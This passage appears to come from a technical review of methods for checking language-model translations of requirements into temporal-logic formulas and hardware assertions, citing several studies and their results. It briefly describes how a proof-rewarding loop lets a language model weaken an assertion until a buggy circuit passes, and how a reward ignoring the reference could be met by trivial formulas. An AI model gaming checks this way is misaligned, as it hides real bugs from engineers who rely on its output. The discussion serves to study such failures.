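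Most wrong formulas never enter the feedback loop because they raise no alarm. The paper reports that 71.6% of wrong outputs parsed and were neither contradictory nor valid. The true share may be nearer 81%, because the paper also reports that 86.2% of all outputs passed these checks and only 27.8% were correct. These figures give only a partial detection rate because they cover single formulas and leave out realizability and vacuity checks.

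Feedback helped more during training. The researchers first trained the model on about 180,000 sentences with known formulas. They then used reinforcement learning to reward outputs that parsed and passed both tests and to penalize those that needed repair. The system translated 27.8% of the test sentences correctly with reinforcement learning and 18.2% without it.

This is the best evidence that sanity checks can improve meaning as well as form. Fewer outputs were rejected, and among the formulas that passed, the share of correct ones rose from about 25% to about 32%. The paper doesn't explain how a reward that ignores the reference formula had this effect. The reward alone would not prevent a model from answering every sentence with a formula that raises no alarm, such as F grant, so the earlier training on correct pairs was probably essential.

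### Proof against an existing design

In chip design, a loop can also use a model checker to test each assertion against a circuit. Mali and Karfa compared three assertion-writing systems on a UART, a circuit that sends and receives data one bit at a time.

| System | Refinement loop | Assertions | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANGAM | yes | 276 | 107 (39%) |
| AssertLLM | no | 249 | 29 (12%) |
| AssertionForge | no | 253 | 27 (11%) |

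*SANGAM* (Gupta, Mali and Karfa, 2025) describes a search that repeatedly picks a promising set of assertions for a signal and asks a language model to improve it, with up to 20 model calls per signal. The feedback consists of syntax errors from the verification tool and comments from a second language model acting as a critic. Mali and Karfa, who also helped to develop SANGAM, credit this loop for SANGAM's lead, but the comparison doesn't isolate the loop's effect because the systems differ in other ways. The feedback doesn't include which assertions the tool could prove, so the result provides little evidence about feedback from proofs. Some of the 107 proofs may also be vacuous, as many of SANGAM's were on other designs.

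Feedback from proofs carries a particular risk, because the circuit itself may be wrong. Mali and Karfa give the example of a faulty adder. One stage of an adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry from the previous stage, and it should produce a carry if at least two of the three are on. The faulty version computes

(A ∧ B) ∨ ((B ∧ carry-in) ∧ (A ∧ carry-in))

The second part can be true only if A and B are both on, so the whole expression reduces to A ∧ B and the incoming carry has no effect.

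Suppose the language model writes the correct assertion, and the model checker finds a counterexample caused by a bug in the circuit. A and the incoming carry are on, B is off, and the circuit produces no carry. If the loop's goal is a proof, the language model can get one by changing the assertion to "there is a carry exactly when A and B are both on". The model checker will prove this, and the bug will stay hidden.

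Mali and Karfa did not run that loop, but they had a language model write 14 assertions from the faulty circuit. When they checked these against a correct adder, only 5 held.

*Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026) describes a loop that is vulnerable to this problem. If an assertion fails, the system uses counterexamples to search for another one that involves the same signals and that the circuit satisfies. Because the new assertion is true of the current circuit, it can reveal unintended changes in later versions but not a bug that is already there.

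Evidence is mixed on whether a faulty design misleads models. *AssertLLM2* (2026), a benchmark for assertion writing, includes a test that gives models both the specification and a faulty circuit. On some designs, the faulty circuit helped models write assertions that exposed the fault, probably because they detected the mismatch with the specification. On larger designs, such as the openMSP430 processor, it made the results substantially worse.

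*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* recommends using the circuit to settle details such as signal names and timing, but not to override the specification. Mali and Karfa agree that assertions should come from the specification, but they also recommend returning counterexamples to the model, which lets the circuit's behaviour influence the assertions. A safer loop would first compare each counterexample with the specification and change the assertion only if the specification permits what the circuit did.

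### Feedback from injected faults

A loop that rewards proofs can also accept assertions that are too weak to fail. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) counters this by testing whether the assertions detect faults. In each round, a program makes 20 altered copies of the circuit, called *mutants*, and checks the assertions against each one. A mutant that violates an assertion counts as "killed". If the assertions kill fewer than 85% of the meaningful mutants, the surviving mutants go back to the language model, which tries to strengthen the assertions.

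Six of seven designs reached a rate between 90% and 100%. Four of those six had their best result in the first round, so the high rates reflect the quality of the initial assertions more than the effect of the feedback. The seventh, a memory controller, reached only 36.8% after four rounds.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that some mutants survive because the change has no effect that the proof can detect. For example, a mutation may alter inactive code, or a delay whose effect would appear only after the last step the model checker examines. No correct assertion could kill such a mutant, so sending it back to the language model is pointless at best.

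This loop excludes many vacuous and trivial assertions that a proof alone would accept, but it still treats the existing circuit as correct. In the faulty adder, a mutation could accidentally restore the correct carry. The wrong assertion, that there is a carry exactly when A and B are both on, would then fail on the corrected circuit, and the loop would count that failure as detecting a fault.

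## What has to be added to detect a wrong meaning

To detect a wrong meaning, a check needs some record of the intended one. A person can provide it by judging example traces or by reading a restatement of the formula in plain language. A tool can also compare the formula with rules that engineers already trust, with the source text, or with a design that works. All of these methods can expose wrong formulas that pass every sanity check, but people misjudge examples, and rules, texts and designs contain errors too.

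### People who judge traces

Judging whether one behaviour is acceptable is often easier than reading a formula. Suppose a translator offers G(request → F grant) and GF grant as candidates for "every request is eventually granted". The trace that repeats {} forever, with no requests and no grants, satisfies the first candidate because there is no request to grant, and violates the second, which requires infinitely many grants. An engineer who accepts this trace eliminates GF grant, and one who rejects it eliminates G(request → F grant).

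This is called a *distinguishing trace*. For two candidates φ and ψ, a solver finds one by looking for a trace that satisfies

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

A distinguishing trace satisfies one candidate formula and violates another. If no such trace exists, the candidates are equivalent and the engineer has nothing to decide. Comparing several independent translations can show that they disagree, but a distinguishing trace also lets a person settle the disagreement without reading a formula.

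An earlier tool, LTLTalk, picks the two most likely candidates and asks about a trace that separates them. Each answer may eliminate only one candidate, so n candidates can take n−1 questions. ARTEMIS, the system that Mendoza and colleagues present, looks for a *balanced* trace, which about half of the remaining candidates allow. The difference is already visible with four candidates:

| Trace | G(request → F grant) | G(request → grant) | GF grant | request → F grant |
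|---|---|---|---|---|
| ({}) forever | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| {request}; {grant}; ({}) forever | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| {request}; {grant}; {request}; ({}) forever | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

If the tool starts with the first trace and the engineer accepts it, three candidates remain and two more questions may be needed. If it starts with the second trace, either answer leaves two candidates. The third trace separates the two candidates that allow the second trace, and the first trace separates the two that forbid it, so two questions are always enough.

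When every answer halves the set, n candidates take about log₂ n questions, or about 10 for 1,000 candidates instead of up to 999. But there isn't always a trace that splits the candidates evenly. For example, one candidate may require the first grant at step 0, another at step 1, another at step 2 and so on. No trace satisfies more than one of these, so a rejection eliminates at most one. Mendoza and colleagues argue that such sets are rare, because n candidates can produce 2ⁿ patterns of verdicts and most are close to an even split when n is large. This assumes that all patterns are equally likely, which may not be true of real candidates, so the measured number of questions is better evidence.

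ARTEMIS also keeps the traces simple. A language model first splits the requirement into fragments and translates each one into restricted English, such as the kind used by NASA's FRET tool. The user confirms that the fragments leave nothing out, then answers questions about one fragment at a time. In a requirement for an autopilot, the fragment about pulling the aircraft up had nine candidates, which differed in when the pull-up must happen and how long it must last. The traces for this fragment showed only the pull-up signal, and three questions were enough, where up to eight could have been needed.

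The researchers tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five sources, including a medical ventilator, aircraft software and robots. They counted a translation as successful if at least one of ten candidates was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. For requirements with more than ten candidates, LTLTalk needed on average 2.52 times as many traces as ARTEMIS to reach a plausible formula. The most traces needed for any requirement was 93 with LTLTalk and 11 with ARTEMIS.

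In that comparison, a program rather than a person accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. Engineers make mistakes, and one wrong answer permanently eliminates the correct formula. Some might reject the trace without requests because they expect requests to occur, even though the requirement doesn't forbid such a trace. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a related method for finite traces that can restrict its questions to traces the environment can produce. This should prevent people from rejecting a trace merely because it could never happen.

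The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so every requirement had at least one plausible candidate. On its own, the language model produced no plausible formula for 14% of the requirements, even with up to 1,000 attempts per requirement.

Even if all the candidates are wrong, the questions can still leave exactly one. Suppose the only candidates are GF grant and G(request → grant), and the engineer wants every request granted eventually. The engineer correctly accepts the trace without requests, which eliminates GF grant, and the tool returns G(request → grant). With only one candidate left, it never asks about a grant that comes after its request. A tool could reduce this risk by showing a few more traces that the remaining formula forbids, such as {request}; {grant}; ({}) forever, which this engineer would accept.

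### Restatements in plain language

A person can also read a description of the formula. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) applies this idea to signal temporal logic, which is similar to LTL but has numerical signals and time limits. For example, `F[0,300] closed` means something is closed at some moment in the next 300 seconds, and `G[0,300] closed` means it is closed throughout.

In one example, the requirement was that a window blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. A small language model translated it as F[0,300] closed. The system restated this formula as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that being closed at one instant was not enough, and the model changed F to G. The component that writes the restatement receives only the formula, so it cannot use the requirement to correct the error in the restatement. Someone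 then compares the restatement with what the author wanted, a step that Hall and Eiers's round-trip test does not include.

The main experiment used 500 requirements and seven models, with up to ten rounds each. A panel of three language models stood in for the user and voted on whether each restatement matched the requirement. If it did not, the system sent the translator a correction in English. Five of the models show the range of results:

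| Model | First formula correct | Accepted within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% |

The last column, which the paper calls accuracy, actually counts the panel's acceptances. The two measures are close as long as the panel is reliable. Experts who audited 634 accepted formulas found 629 correct. Ye and Yin also tested a less reliable judge by adding false acceptances at a rate of 10%. Qwen2.5-7B then appeared to succeed on 92.0% of the requirements, but the share of formulas that were actually correct fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. A user who skims the restatements could have the same effect.

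The corrections helped because of their content. When the researchers replaced them with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again, Qwen2.5-7B reached 50.0% instead of 76.0%, and Qwen3.8-27B reached 88.0% instead of 98.0%. Some corrections also added information missing from the original text. Of the 500 requirements, 43 lacked a detail such as a threshold or a time limit, and the simulated user could draw on an expert's completed version.

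In a smaller study, people judged the restatements. They accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 sessions with the four strongest models. The study doesn't report whether the accepted formulas were what the participants wanted. A restatement is also in English, so it can be as ambiguous as the original sentence. In a comparison with experts on 400 cases, the panel's only false acceptance involved an unclear grouping of "and" and "or".

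### Rules that engineers already trust

Many systems have safety rules that apply to every task. If engineers have written these rules as formulas, a solver can test whether a new specification implies them. Suppose G(cancel → ¬grant) is such a rule for every controller of the kind described earlier, and a translator returns G(cancel → grant). The faulty specification passes the realizability and vacuity checks. But the trace that starts with {cancel, grant} and continues with {} forever satisfies the specification's guarantees and violates the rule, so the solver detects the error.

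The comparison checks only the requirements that the rules cover. If the translator instead replaces G(request → F grant) with F(request → F grant) and gets the other guarantee right, the specification still implies the rule but allows a controller to ignore almost every request.

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes AutoSafeLTL, a system built around this test. It uses Büchi automata to check whether the new formula implies each rule. If the formula doesn't imply a rule, one language model explains the counterexample and another revises the formula.

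The researchers tested AutoSafeLTL with GPT-4 on 50 driving instructions and a single rule. Only one of the 50 initial formulas implied the rule. The system eventually returned 36 formulas, all of which implied it, because the system never returns a formula that fails this test. For the other 14 instructions, it returned nothing within 25 rounds, either because the tools crashed or because no suitable formula existed. The researchers put the formulas' consistency with the original instructions at 88%. Some of the differences were deliberate, since the system may change a task to make it comply with the rule.

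The method takes the rules to be correct, and the one in this experiment is doubtful. With shorter signal names, it is

G((straight ∨ right) → (right → (straight → left))) → G(onward ∧ arrived)

In the paper's explanation, the arrows give the order of manoeuvres: a right turn, a straight stretch, a left turn and then arrival. In LTL, however, an arrow means "if … then" at a single step. With that meaning and the arrows grouped as shown, a trace satisfies the rule in only two cases. Either at some step the car both turns right and goes straight without turning left, or onward and arrived are both true at every step. Neither case has much to do with safe driving, so a proof that a formula implies this rule is little evidence of safety.

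A contradictory formula would pass as well, because it has no traces that could violate a rule. Engineers therefore still need a satisfiability check.

### The source text

A language model can judge whether a formula matches its sentence, but it may be wrong. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) breaks this judgment into smaller ones and arranges them so that one kind of mistake does no harm.

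A formula is *sufficient* if everything it allows is acceptable under the sentence, and *necessary* if it allows everything that is acceptable. A correct translation is both. For "every request is eventually granted", G(request → grant) is sufficient but too strict, and F(request → F grant) is necessary but too loose.

A formula may need to be only sufficient or only necessary, depending on its role. A guarantee should be sufficient, since otherwise a system could satisfy it and still do something unacceptable. An assumption should be necessary, because designers who rely on it must not assume more than the sentence states.

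To find a sufficient formula, the method works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidates for the sentence.
2. A solver determines which candidates imply which others.
3. Starting from the strictest candidates, the search considers looser ones. For each step from a stricter formula u to a looser formula v, a language model judges only the extra cases, v ∧ ¬u.
4. If all the extra cases are acceptable under the sentence, the search moves to v. Otherwise, it stays at u.

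Suppose the candidates, from strictest to loosest, are G(request → grant), G(request → F grant) and request → F grant. Moving from the first formula to the second adds traces in which every request gets a grant, but some grants come after the step in which the request was made. The sentence permits these traces, so the search continues. Moving to the third formula adds traces in which a request after step 0 never gets a grant. The sentence forbids these, so the search stops at G(request → F grant), which is the correct formula.

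A second search works up from the loosest candidates to find the strictest necessary ones. If the two searches end at different formulas, the candidates leave the cases between them unsettled. In one example, the sentence required all methods of a web service to have logging enabled. Of ten candidates, four required logging for any methods that exist, and three also required that at least one method exist. The two readings differ only for a service without methods, which satisfies the looser one vacuously. An engineer can then be asked whether such a service should meet the requirement.

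Acar and Goldweber prove that the selected formula is sufficient if the language model never wrongly accepts a step. A wrong rejection only leaves the formula stricter than necessary. If the candidates are poor, the search should return an overly strict formula or report that it found none. This is an advantage over judging traces, which can leave a wrong formula as the only one left. The proofs don't depend on which logic is used and would cover LTL, but the experiments used first-order formulas about settings in Amazon's cloud.

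The researchers started with 64 safety properties. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent, so no choice was needed. For the other 20, they compared the choices made by four methods with an expert's choice, which they confirmed by deploying test configurations.

| Method | Matches the expert | Sufficient but too strict | Not sufficient | No formula selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent meaning | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
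| A language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A language model judges each candidate as a whole | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Search with step-by-step judgments | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth methods used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the improvement comes from the smaller questions. In these 20 cases, the searches accepted 30 steps. A solver could decide 23 of them and confirmed all but one. That error did not affect the selected formula, but it shows that the condition in the proof does not always hold.

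In a larger study of 152 statements, three formulas were too loose because of the model's errors. For ten more statements, no candidate was sufficient. The search should have reported this, but the implementation assumes without checking that the strictest candidates are sufficient. The researchers found these cases by hand and counted them as if the system had declined to answer. They conclude that the method was safe in at least 149 of 152 cases. They inspected only the selections a language model had flagged, however, so 149 is better read as an upper limit.

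Because of the same shortcut, if all the candidates share one wrong meaning, the search doesn't test whether that meaning is sufficient. One model also wrote the candidates, judged the steps and flagged suspicious results, so a single misreading could affect all three tasks. A sufficient guarantee may also be unrealizable, as G(request → grant) is when combined with G(cancel → ¬grant), so engineers still need the realizability check.

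### A reference design

If a trusted design exists, engineers can test machine-written formulas against it. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) use an original design this way to judge assertions written by Claude Opus 5.5. They worked with four circuits from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and looked for faults that the project's own tests miss. For example, the tests for one circuit never measure the delay between its pulses.

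The researchers inserted 564 faults, and the tests missed 241 of them. After removing duplicates, changes with no effect and other unsuitable cases, they had 68 faults to look for. For each one, the language model compared the documentation with a record of the signals during the tests and reported apparent contradictions. It then wrote assertions about these contradictions, taking the required behaviour from the documentation, and a model checker tested the assertions on both the faulty and the original circuit.

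An assertion *qualified* if it failed on the faulty circuit, held on the original, and had a trigger that could occur in the original. The last condition excludes vacuous proofs. Of 167 assertions, 71 qualified, and together they exposed 41 of the 68 faults. Another 86 failed on the original circuit and therefore counted as false positives. The remaining 10 were vacuous, undecided or held on both circuits.

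Of the 86 false positives, 67 came from three of the four circuits and were accurate translations of documented requirements that the original circuit does not meet. According to the documentation for a pattern generator, for instance, disabling a channel is equivalent to resetting it, but in the circuit, a channel disabled partway through a pattern stays active. This contradiction explains all 31 false positives for that circuit. In the fourth circuit, most of the false positives set tighter time limits than the circuit meets.

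A team that trusted the circuit would discard those 31 assertions, although they translate the text correctly. If it trusted the documentation instead, it might change a circuit that works as its designers wanted.

The original circuits served only to evaluate the method. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues point out that a real project has no version known to be free of faults. An engineer on such a project would receive each failing assertion with its counterexample and decide whether the circuit or the assertion is wrong.
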